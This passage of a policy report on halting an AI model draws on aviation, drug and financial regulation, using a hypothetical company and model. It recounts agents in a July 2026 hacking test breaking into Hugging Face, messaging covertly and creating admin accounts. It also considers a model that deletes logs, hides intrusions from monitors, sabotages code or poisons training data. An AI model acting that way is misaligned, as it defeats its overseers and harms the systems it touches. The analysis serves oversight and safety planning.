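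A deadline limits the damage if Larkfield has misjudged the risk, and it stops an agent that would otherwise keep itself running by never completing its task. A calculation that ignores these two possibilities would never justify a deadline. Under an exponential distribution, an agent that has already run for ten hours still needs four more on average, the same as when it started, so if letting it continue was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile at every later hour.

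How often the agents save their state also affects the choice. If they save every ten minutes, a hard stop for all 10,000 loses about 830 agent-hours of work. If they never save, and Larkfield has been starting tasks of this kind at a steady rate, the stop loses about 40,000 agent-hours. A company whose agents save often can therefore stop more of them at once for the same loss of work.

### A clause from the 737 MAX grounding

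When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, it included a rule for work in progress, in this case flights already in the air. The grounding came three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) took effect immediately, but it let aircraft in flight continue to their "soonest planned landing" and forbade them to take off again. A flight-tracking map showed around three dozen of the planes in the air at the time of the announcement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

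The rule works well because it lets each flight end at its planned destination and forbids the next takeoff. Airlines could also get special permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair. The FAA set penalties for each flight, so it is clearer how to count violations than it is for agents under the FRONTIER Act.

Agents differ from aircraft in ways that call for a stricter rule. Nobody can hard-stop an aircraft in mid-air, whereas Larkfield can cut off an agent at any moment and will often do little harm by it. An aircraft must also land before its fuel runs out, but an agent can run for as long as it has servers, so the clause needs a time limit. The Secretary could expand the entry on agents in Larkfield's order to say:

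> An agent working on a task when Larkfield receives this order may finish it, but must stop within two hours and may not start another task or a sub-agent. An agent that can change shared code or start cloud jobs may continue only to its next save point. An agent that can reach outside networks must stop at once. The Secretary may permit a named agent to run again, in a sealed environment, only to repair unfinished work.

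The last sentence corresponds to the permits for empty aircraft. It would help when Larkfield finds a half-converted database that only Tern can easily fix. A regulator would have to write different exceptions for other kinds of work in progress, such as the treatment of patients already taking a drug.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A clause of this kind assumes the company knows which agents are its own. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until a week after the intrusion ended. The agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards switched off, and most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

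The scale of the test would have made it difficult to halt the agents manually. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that 700 joined the attack.

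Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the break-in. Its staff ended it by closing the weaknesses, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first had refused to process the attack data, so it used an open-weight model on its own servers. When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind the attack. A victim can evidently defend itself without knowing this, but it can't stop the agents at their source.

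OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop them. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and staff traced it to a run of the same hacking test. The people on call advised that staff did not need to stop the run. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A hacking test is bound to produce suspicious activity, so the decision was harder to get right at the time than it looks in hindsight. For the same reason, staff need to agree on a stopping rule before such a test begins.

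On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its investigation. OpenAI traced the attack four days after the disclosure, but twelve days after the agents first reached the internet on 8 July. The two companies made the connection by comparing records, which suggests that a regulator could speed up such cases by giving victims and AI developers a common place to report.

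On 20 July, after identifying its agents as the source, OpenAI stopped the running tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and had locked the weights. OpenAI says all training and inference with the main model and its derivatives ended on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. OpenAI had full control of its own systems and strong reason to hurry, but it took nine days after identifying its agents to shut down the last known copy, compared with the two hours that Larkfield's order allows.

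## How drug regulators stop a treatment people are already taking

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acts against a drug, it has to decide what happens to current patients as well as whether anyone new may start. People may take a drug for years, and stopping suddenly will harm some of them. By contrast, the FAA could ground the 737 MAX and still let every aircraft in the air finish its journey, because a flight ends within hours.

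### From a request to an immediate suspension

The table lists the main US tools from weakest to strongest. The sponsor is the company or person responsible for a clinical trial.

| Tool | Who decides | Evidence | How the company hears | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | FDA officials | A belief that the problem is serious enough | Meeting, call or letter | Nothing, unless the company agrees |
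| Clinical hold | Usually the head of the FDA division reviewing the drug | Unreasonable and significant risk to participants, or too little information to judge the risk, among other grounds | By telephone or in writing, with full written reasons later | One or more trials |
| Ordinary withdrawal of approval | The Secretary of Health and Human Services, in practice through the FDA | A finding, after notice and the chance of a hearing, that the drug is unsafe, not shown to be safe or not shown to work, among other grounds | In person, or by registered or certified mail | Marketing of the drug |
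| Imminent-hazard suspension | The Secretary personally | A finding of imminent hazard to public health | The same ways, with the hearing afterwards | Marketing, at once or on a timetable |

Under *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, a federal rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), the FDA may ask a company to give up its hearing and take a drug off the market voluntarily. In return, the FDA skips some of its formal findings and publishes a summary of the company's views beside its own. For trials, the eCFR makes FDA communications about deficiencies "solely advisory" unless a hold order comes with them, so a sponsor knows whether it has to obey. Anthropic had no such rule to consult when officials telephoned in June 2026 and gave it 90 minutes.

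The clinical hold needs the least evidence of the three binding tools. A sponsor must file an application before testing a new drug on people, so the FDA can stop a trial because the sponsor has not supplied enough information to assess the danger. One fault that justifies a hold, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, is a plan to dose every volunteer at the same time, instead of staggering them, when the product might cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. A developer that starts thousands of agents at once on an untried model takes a similar risk.

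Once a drug is on the market, the government must make findings and offer a hearing before withdrawing approval. Sales may continue for a time even after approval is withdrawn. In August 1972 the FDA withdrew approval of DES, a synthetic hormone, for use in animal feed premixes, but let manufacturers sell their stocks until December because it saw no evidence of a public health hazard, according to OpenJurist's *Hess Clark Division of Rhodia Inc v. Food & Drug Administration*.

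The imminent-hazard power, in section 355(e) of title 21 of the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary suspend a drug's approval before holding a hearing. The Secretary cannot delegate the decision. Under another rule in the eCFR, a suspension also stops generic versions that refer to the suspended drug. Officials can find these products easily because each generic maker's application identifies the original drug. Wren, the small model that Larkfield trained to imitate Tern, would be much harder to find unless Larkfield had recorded where Wren's training data came from.

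### Patients already in a trial

A clinical hold on a running trial bars the sponsor from enrolling anyone new. Patients already in the study should also come off the drug, unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue "in the interest of patient safety". The default is strict because nobody has yet established that the drug is safe, and the participants may be in danger.

The exception matters when stopping a drug is also dangerous. For example, suddenly stopping a trial drug that controls epilepsy can bring on seizures, so the FDA could let participants reduce their doses over several weeks while their doctors introduce another medicine. The rule sets no tapering schedule, and the right one would depend on the drug and the patient.

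Some holds have little to do with danger. A loosely designed study may be drawing volunteers away from a better one, there may not be enough of the drug for both, or another treatment may have shown a better balance of benefit and risk. In these cases the FDA ordinarily intends to stop only new enrolment in trials that have no comparison group running at the same time, and to let existing patients keep the drug. Archived FDA guidance explains that a hold can also be partial.

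If continuing a trial presents an "immediate and substantial danger", the director of the relevant FDA centre must terminate the application by written notice. The sponsor must then end every trial under it and recall or otherwise deal with the unused drug. If the sponsor itself discovers an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the affected trials within five working days. It must also tell the FDA, the ethics boards and every investigator who has ever taken part.

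Five working days would be far too long for an agent that has a power company's passwords. But the record-keeping behind the rule would suit AI well. A sponsor has to record which investigator received each shipment, when, how much and from which batch. If Larkfield had kept similar records for copies of Tern's weights, its staff would have known about the forgotten server, demo-7, before the order arrived.

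### Phenformin in 1977

Phenformin lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin. In some patients it also caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that is often fatal. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking it off the market, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977). On 22 April 1977 a consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned the Secretary, Joseph Califano, to suspend it as an imminent hazard. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings on 6 May and held a public hearing on the petition a week later. Califano issued the suspension on 25 July, 94 days after the petition, which was the first time any Secretary had used the power.

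Califano's order gave the manufacturers 90 days, until 23 October, to end general marketing, so that patients could change treatment in an orderly way. After that, a small number of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks could still get phenformin through a limited distribution system.

Sales of phenformin were allowed to continue for three months after the drug was declared an imminent hazard. The FDA's Bureau of Drugs estimated that lactic acidosis affected between 0.25 and 4 of every 1,000 users each year and killed about half of them, or between 4 and 60 people a month. Those figures imply roughly 370,000 users. If they all kept taking phenformin for the full 90 days, between 12 and 180 would die. If they switched at a steady pace over that period, about half as many would die, between 6 and 90.

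One of Califano's five criteria for an imminent hazard was the risk to current patients of removing the drug immediately, given the other therapies available and how patients would adjust to them. Some would need a stricter diet, and others would have to start insulin. On the steady-pace assumption, the delay gave the average patient at most about a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying from phenformin. That risk was worth accepting if stopping the drug overnight was more dangerous. A 30-day deadline would have cut the expected deaths to between 2 and 30, but about 12,000 patients a day would have had to change treatment instead of 4,000. Califano could perhaps have set a shorter deadline for patients who could switch easily, though doctors would have had to identify them first.

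Seven doctors and six patients sued, arguing that "imminent" meant a crisis and that much of the evidence was old. They also objected to the 90-day delay and the limited distribution system, which they considered unlawful. The *Forsham* case record shows that the court denied them an injunction in an order filed on 21 October, two days before the deadline, and issued its opinion on 25 October. The judge held that a hazard can be imminent without being a crisis if serious harm is substantially likely before the ordinary proceedings could realistically finish. He also noted that under the law the Secretary "may" suspend approval immediately but does not have to, and found that the power to phase out the drug was implied.

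This interpretation of "imminent" gives officials something to measure. In Larkfield's case, they could ask whether Tern's agents were likely to cause serious harm before the Secretary could make the full finding needed for a final order. An AI law should also say explicitly that an order may stop some uses later than others, since Califano had to rely on a judge to infer that power.

The same consumer group later sought an imminent-hazard suspension of two arthritis drugs, Butazolidin and Tandearil. Seven months later, Secretary Margaret Heckler instead asked for changes to the drugs' labels, according to Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone-Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*. The FDA left open the possibility of seeking the drugs' removal if doctors kept prescribing them inappropriately.

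### Elevidys in July 2025

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. When a wider dispute began in July 2025, its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, had already stopped shipping it for patients who could not walk. Two such patients had died of acute liver failure after treatment. A third person had died of the same cause in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy.

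On Friday 18 July the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on clinical hold and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta had to obey the hold, but it refused the request. The FDA could not use section 355(e) because Elevidys is a biological product, licensed under a separate statute. That statute has its own suspension power, which the FDA did not use.

Sarepta (2025) described the FDA's request as "informal", said it arrived shortly after 2:30 p.m., and complained that the company had first heard about it from the media. It argued that its data showed no new or changed danger to patients who could walk, and that the third death involved a different product, dose and manufacturing process. The FDA was concerned that both therapies used the same type of virus to carry a gene into the body. Both arguments were reasonable, since a shared component makes a shared danger plausible,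 but all three people who died were unable to walk. Officials would face much the same question if a fault appeared in Tern and they had to decide whether to halt Wren as well.

Sarepta gave way on Monday 21 July, announcing that it would pause all US shipments from the close of business the next day. In the company's statement, its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said it needed to keep a "productive and positive working relationship" with the FDA. The FDA still had to approve a new label for Elevidys and decide what would happen to the limb-girdle trials, so Sarepta had a lot to lose by refusing. An AI developer that needed nothing else from its regulator could refuse a request for much longer.

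Patients receive Elevidys as a single infusion, so nobody was halfway through a course. Sarepta acknowledged in a letter to families that the pause affected those who had appointments or were preparing for treatment. Preparation includes blood tests and corticosteroids. Duchenne gets worse over time, and shipments for patients who could no longer walk had already stopped, so some of those waiting could have lost their chance of treatment during a long pause. Halting shipments could not undo the infusion for patients who had already received it, and they still needed the weekly liver tests that the label requires for the first three months.

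On 28 July the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk, while shipments for other patients remained on hold. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) reports that an investigation had found the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil unrelated to Elevidys. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* describes the decision as puzzling, because the FDA's announcement did not address the three deaths that had prompted the pause. The FDA's release of 18 July had not mentioned the boy in Brazil. Sarepta and the families would have known better what to expect if the original request had set conditions for lifting the pause.

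In November the FDA approved a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and limited Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk. It also asked Sarepta to follow 200 people for at least a year after treatment, according to CureDuchenne's *FDA approves new safety warning and updated prescribing information for Sarepta's Elevidys*. The final restriction was close to the one Sarepta had adopted before the FDA requested a wider pause in July. This supports the company's narrower approach, although the FDA could not have been sure at the time that it was right, and the wider pause lasted only about a week.

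### Applying these rules to agents

Clinical holds are a better model for internal use than either kind of action against a marketed drug. Withdrawing approval stops a manufacturer from supplying patients, but Larkfield is both the manufacturer and the main user of Tern. A clinical hold applies to a product its developer is already using under its own supervision but not yet selling. To give an AI regulator the same power to halt use because information is missing, Congress would probably have to require developers to file something before internal use begins. That would be harder than for drugs because engineers may change an internal model every week, while a trial drug has a fixed composition.

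The rule for existing patients partly applies to AI agents. New work should stop first, and running work should stop too unless the regulator permits it to continue. But interrupting a treatment can itself harm the patient, whereas interrupting an agent's task usually matters only because of the people who rely on it. If Tern is allowed to keep moving a hospital's records, the purpose should be to protect the hospital, and the permission should end as soon as someone else can safely finish the job. An engineer or an older model can often take over a task from its saved files, while each phenformin patient needed a doctor to choose another treatment and check that it worked.

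Tapering rarely makes sense for agents. A patient's body may need time to adjust to a lower dose, but Tern does not need time to adjust to fewer servers, and any agents left running could still use the stolen passwords. Tapering is easier to justify for the slow-building dangers that suit a drain, because it gives engineers time to change how they work.

The phenformin timetable also depended on the kind of harm. Each patient faced a small, separate risk, and the Bureau of Drugs could estimate how many would die if use continued for another month. But one Tern agent could black out a whole region on the first day of a 90-day changeover. The people who lost power would also have gained nothing from Tern's continued use, whereas patients still taking phenformin were getting treatment for their diabetes.

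## Keeping the company working without the model

Califano allowed 90 days for phenformin because patients needed time to switch to other treatments. Larkfield has two hours to stop Tern, so any substitute has to be ready before the order arrives. The more the company's work relies on the model, the more preparation this takes. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on such reliance.

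### What the figures on reliance measure

Anthropic reported in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September, a figure repeated in the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains an earlier figure, more than 80 per cent in May, as the share of lines entering the company's production codebase that it could attribute to Claude. That share probably understates Claude's part, because the attribution system has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders had already been quoting 90 per cent or more for a wider count that included scripts and experimental code, so a change in counting could explain part of the rise from May to September.

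Neither figure shows how much slower Anthropic would be without Claude, because agents write a lot of code that nobody would have paid a person to write. One guess, in a 2025 post from Redwood Research, was that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code. Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was about four times as much output, which Anthropic thought somewhat too high.

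If AI makes a company 1.8 times as fast, and its staff can go back to their old methods, losing all AI cuts its pace to about 56 per cent of what it was with AI. If AI actually makes the company four times as fast, the pace falls to 25 per cent. Both figures are well above the 10 per cent that one might infer from the share of code written by AI.

The other prominent figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August. The measure uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that the share rose from 1 per cent in March, and that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work but did none of it fully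 autonomously. A model does the grading, and a summary on a Korean developers' forum, Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), notes that a third party or another company's model would need to check it.

The 90 per cent figure matters more than the 26 per cent figure in a halt, because a researcher who directs the work but relies on Claude to run the experiments also loses that help when the model stops. The index doesn't measure whether a person could take over the work that Claude leads.

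Outsiders have confirmed part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator estimating how much a halt would disrupt the company would need to see that evidence.

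### Four kinds of dependence

When a company halts a model, some of the work that depends on it can fail much sooner than the rest. The table sorts Larkfield's dependence on Tern into four kinds.

| What depends on Tern | When it fails | What an order should do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that call Tern while they run | Within seconds | Stop them, apart from stated exceptions |
| Code that Tern wrote | When someone next has to change or repair it | Leave it running unless there are signs of sabotage |
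| Data and models made with Tern's help | When the data runs out, or a hidden fault appears | Decide by whether they could carry the danger |
| Staff who no longer know the systems | At the first serious breakdown | Allow a narrow exception for repairs if necessary |

Engineers rarely think about some of the tools that call the model, such as automated code review, which Anthropic already uses. If Larkfield's software rejects any change that Tern hasn't reviewed, nobody can change the code once Tern is off, even to fix the weakness that let Tern's agents reach the power company. Larkfield could let changes through unreviewed, but it would lose real protection. Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. It would be better to require a second engineer's approval whenever the automated reviewer doesn't respond.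 Larkfield has to make this choice separately for every check that uses Tern, preferably when there is no emergency.

Ordinary code that Tern wrote keeps running after the halt, because it does not depend on the model. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. Switching Claude off would not bring the errors back. But the engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years, so revising it by hand could take a long time. Each engineer also has more code to maintain. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

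Larkfield's order names Plover, so Plover stops too. Under a narrower order, Plover's training could continue on the exercises Tern had already written. With six million in stock and 400,000 used each day, the halt would start to affect training after 15 days, when the exercises ran out. A company that expected an order might build up a large stock in advance.

The loss of knowledge among staff is the hardest of the four to see. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Of those surveyed, 42 per cent used Claude every day to understand existing code. Some took questions to Claude that they would once have asked a colleague, and some worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and judge code. The study recorded impressions and did not test anyone's skills. But by the spring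 of 2026 one employee had written no code for about five months, and another described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

A breakdown during a halt would show how well people still understood the company's systems. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave the problem to Claude, which found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic estimated that this would normally have taken two to three days. During a halt, Larkfield's engineers might need longer than that if they had never read the software that failed.

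### When the model is also the guard

Most tools can stay off for a few days with only some lost work. Security monitoring is an exception, because attackers may be active during those days and people cannot do the job by hand. In August, according to Reuters, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and the company screened every action before an agent could carry it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 that month. People reviewed only about 50 cases a week, by Park's account. Reviewing a billion decisions at ten seconds each would take nearly 2.8 million hours, or a month of full-time work for more than 17,000 people.

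Halting Tern stops the copy that monitors Larkfield's agents, but it also stops most of the agents that need monitoring. The danger comes when Larkfield moves its engineers to agents running on Osprey, its older model, before another monitor is ready. Similarly, if Tern screens the public's requests to Osprey for attempts to get help with biological weapons, halting Tern leaves those requests unscreened. In both cases, Larkfield can hold back Osprey until another safeguard is in place. That costs money, but Larkfield then doesn't have to weigh the danger from Tern against the danger of losing a safeguard.

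Outsiders will keep trying to break in during the halt, so Larkfield's order lets one copy of Tern check the logs for 72 hours. Whether that copy is a better guard than Osprey depends on how likely the Secretary thinks it is to hide intrusions. Suppose that in tests Tern catches 95 per cent of planted intrusions and Osprey catches 80 per cent, but that Tern reports none if it is hiding them. If *q* is the probability that Tern is hiding intrusions, its expected miss rate is 5 per cent plus 95 per cent of *q*. That equals Osprey's 20 per cent when *q* is about 16 per cent. Other copies of Tern have already deleted log entries, so the Secretary could reasonably put *q* above that. Running both models for the 72 hours is safer than choosing one, provided that the copy of Tern can only report what it finds and cannot alter the logs.

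The lasting remedy is to use a different model for monitoring from the start, so that monitoring continues when the company halts its main model. A fault in the main model would also be less likely to affect the monitor. But the monitor would often be weaker than the agents it watches. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider whether shutdown measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it does not mention safeguards inside the AI company.

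### An older model, a rival's model or people

The same bill includes moving dependent work to "a backup system" or an earlier version only as something for the Secretary to consider when writing rules on shutdown capability. The bill's list of actions for an emergency order does not include such a move, although the list is not exhaustive and the Secretary could probably add it. An order to switch to a backup would not help much if the company had never built one.

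An older model is the quickest substitute. Larkfield already has Osprey, its engineers know it, and it can run on the servers freed by halting Tern. But a model even a few months old may be much less capable. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose from about 26 per cent to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. The comparison is rough, because the kinds of task changed over that time and a Claude model judged the results, but it suggests that Larkfield would have to give Osprey smaller and better-defined jobs. The evaluator should also test Osprey for Tern's fault before thousands of agents start using it, especially if Larkfield trained both models on the same data.

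A rival's model is less likely to have the same fault and may be just as capable, but Larkfield would be sending its code, and perhaps details of an unresolved security problem, to a competitor. Suppliers' terms also commonly forbid customers to use their products to build competing models, which would rule out much of Larkfield's research. An open-weight model on Larkfield's own servers avoids both difficulties, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on it. Such models are some months behind the best, but may be good enough for repairs and log-checking.

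People do not share the model's faults, but there are too few people to take over all its work. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and during a halt the same people would also have to write and debug more of it. But in the 2025 survey, staff estimated that 27 per cent of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude, and much of this can presumably wait. Perez wants safeguards for AI failures to include fallbacks that do not depend on AI. For Larkfield, that might mean printed instructions for restarting its main services, and at least two engineers for each service who have restarted it by hand.

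A sensible plan sorts work by what would happen if it waited a week. Osprey and a few engineers could keep customer services and payroll going, people alone could handle passwords and access controls, and new features could wait. Bank regulators make a similar distinction when they close a failed bank but keep its customers' payments moving. Larkfield should not be the only judge of what is essential. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. A company that believed this would be tempted to classify its research as essential.

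### Whether an order should reach what the model made

So far, Larkfield has kept everything that Tern produced before the halt. A 2021 order by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is a precedent for taking such things away. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, had misled users about facial recognition and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. The order, which Everalbum accepted in a settlement, required it to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' improperly obtained data. The order covered models built even partly with that data, a broader test than the FRONTIER Act's "in substantial part".

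The Everalbum order shows that a regulator can trace a fault into later products and demand their deletion. But its purpose was to stop a company from keeping what it had gained by deceiving people. Larkfield obtained Tern's code lawfully, and an order against Tern is meant to prevent a future harm. Deleting a payroll program that Tern wrote would not make a blackout less likely. Everalbum also had to remove only a limited group of facial recognition models, whereas a company that deleted 90 per cent of its recent code would lose much of its security software and would probably have to close. Because Everalbum settled, no court decided how far the FTC's power to demand deletion extended.

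The parallel is much closer for anything that Larkfield makes with Tern after receiving the order. If it secretly kept a copy running and used the output to train Plover, letting it keep Plover would reward the violation. An order could include a term requiring the company to forfeit such work. For work done before the order, the Secretary should have to show that a product could carry the danger. A product can do so long after the tool has finished its work. In 1979, for example, US nuclear regulators shut five reactors because of an error in software that engineers had used to design their piping.

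Where a product may carry the danger, Larkfield should lock it away, as it does with Tern's weights, because poisoned exercises are evidence too.

### Reading six months of code

The main reason to review a halted model's past work is the risk of sabotage. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could put exploitable weaknesses into code or poison its successor's training data. They suggest that developers disclose what proportion of changes to their training pipelines a human expert reviews. A company that had already reviewed most of these changes would have much less to check after a halt.

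Suppose, to use invented figures, that Tern added 12 million lines to Larkfield's code in six months and nobody read most of them closely. Reading everything carefully once, at 200 lines an hour, would take 60,000 hours, or 20 weeks for a hundred reviewers who each read for 30 hours a week. Ranking the code by how much damage a hidden flaw could do shortens the job considerably.

| Code that Tern wrote | Lines | Method | Reviewer-hours |
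|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords, access controls, logging and model training | 360,000 | Two people read it separately, at 100 lines an hour | 7,200 |
| Other software that handles customer data or faces outside networks | 2,040,000 | One person reads it, at 200 lines an hour | 10,200 |
| Everything else | 9,600,000 | Automatic scan; one person reads a random 1 per cent, at 200 lines an hour | 480 |
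| **Total** | **12,000,000** | | **17,880** |

The same hundred people could finish this in six weeks, but it would not prove the code clean. If two readers each catch half of the well-hidden flaws, independently of each other, together they still miss a quarter. The random sample is useful for measuring common mistakes but even less reliable for finding a few deliberate ones. If Tern had hidden ten flaws in the lowest-priority code, a 1 per cent sample would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including even one.

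Osprey or a rival's model could read all 12 million lines quickly, and Larkfield should use one. Larkfield should first plant some flaws in the code to see how many the model finds. It should also account for the possibility that Tern wrote the tests the code has to pass. For the most sensitive systems, restoring a version from before Tern, or rewriting a small program by hand, may take less work than trying to prove that nothing is wrong.

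Training data is harder to review, because each exercise may look harmless and the fault may appear only in a model trained on thousands of them. Larkfield could train two small models, one with Tern's exercises and one without, and compare how they behave in a sealed environment. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the order would automatically cover the model trained on Tern's exercises, so Larkfield would need the Secretary's permission to train it.

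### A practice halt

A company can find many of these problems with little disruption by switching its model off for practice. The AI Kill Switch Act does not call for such drills. Larkfield could start with one team for an hour and work up to the whole company for a day. Some drills should be unannounced, because engineers who know the date will finish their urgent work beforehand. The log-checking copy of Tern should stay on until its substitute has been shown to work.

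A short drill may not test whether staff can repair code that Tern wrote. Tools that call Tern will fail in the first few minutes, but a day may pass without anyone needing to make such a repair. The organiser should therefore plant a fault in a copy of an important system and time how long staff take to fix it. An outside evaluator should choose the fault and the date, since a company that sets its own test may make it easy.

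Here is how a first full-day drill at Larkfield might go:

| Measurement | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the last request to Tern fails | 2 hours | 3 hours 10 minutes; a forgotten batch job kept running |
| Automatic checks that block all code changes when Tern is off | 0 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Standard tasks that Osprey completes | 60 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Planted intrusions that Osprey detects | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
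| Time for staff to repair the planted fault | 4 hours | 11 hours |

The blocked code changes are the most urgent result because they would prevent Larkfield from repairing anything else. Engineers could probably fix them within a week. The slow repair is more serious in the long run. Larkfield might ask each team to maintain one of its systems without Tern for a few days every month, which would slow work somewhat all year round.

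The drill is fairly cheap. If 400 engineers work at half their usual pace for eight hours, Larkfield loses 1,600 hours of work, or $240,000 at $150 an hour. Larkfield also learns roughly what a real halt would cost per day. The Secretary needs the same number to decide whether an order is worth issuing. Without the drill, the Secretary would have to rely on an estimate from a company with a strong incentive to overstate it.

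## How financial regulators stop trading and close banks

Larkfield's practice halt starts when someone decides to switch Tern off, but some trading halts on US stock exchanges start automatically when prices fall by an amount the exchanges agreed on in advance. Financial regulators can also suspend trading in one company's shares, order a bank to end a dangerous practice, or take over a failed bank and run it.

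### Halts that start automatically

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading on every US exchange when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below its previous close. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a fall of 7 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent does so again, but neither has any effect from 3:25 p.m. onward. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day. Under a similar rule, trading in a single share pauses for five minutes if its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes and doesn't move back within 15 seconds.

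The market-wide halts were introduced after the October 1987 crash, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 23 per cent in one session. They are rare in the United States. Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?* reports that the halt of 9 March 2020 was the first since 1997, and another followed three days later. A 3.7 per cent fall in November 2026, which *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) calls a plunge, was only about half the size needed to trigger a halt. Halts have been more frequent in South Korea, where the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes on 6 November after its main index fell by more than 8 per cent. This was its tenth use of a circuit breaker in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

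A circuit breaker halts trading whether or not the sellers are right, which is acceptable because the halt is short and trading resumes automatically. Larkfield could build something similar for its agents. If its monitoring software normally blocks 30 agent actions an hour, the gateway could cut all agents off from outside networks for 15 minutes whenever the hourly count reaches 300. This count would be a less reliable trigger than a share index, which is public and hard to fake, because it leaves out any action the monitor fails to catch. An automatic halt would therefore catch a sudden surge of bad behaviour but could easily miss one careful agent.

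The SEC also requires automatic controls inside the firms that send orders to the exchanges. Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in November 2010, requires each broker with direct access to a market to set its own dollar limits on its total exposure. The broker's systems must refuse any order that would exceed those limits, as well as orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates or orders of an absurd size. The broker must keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

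### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, was subject to this rule on 1 August 2012, when its software began buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, explains how the failure happened.

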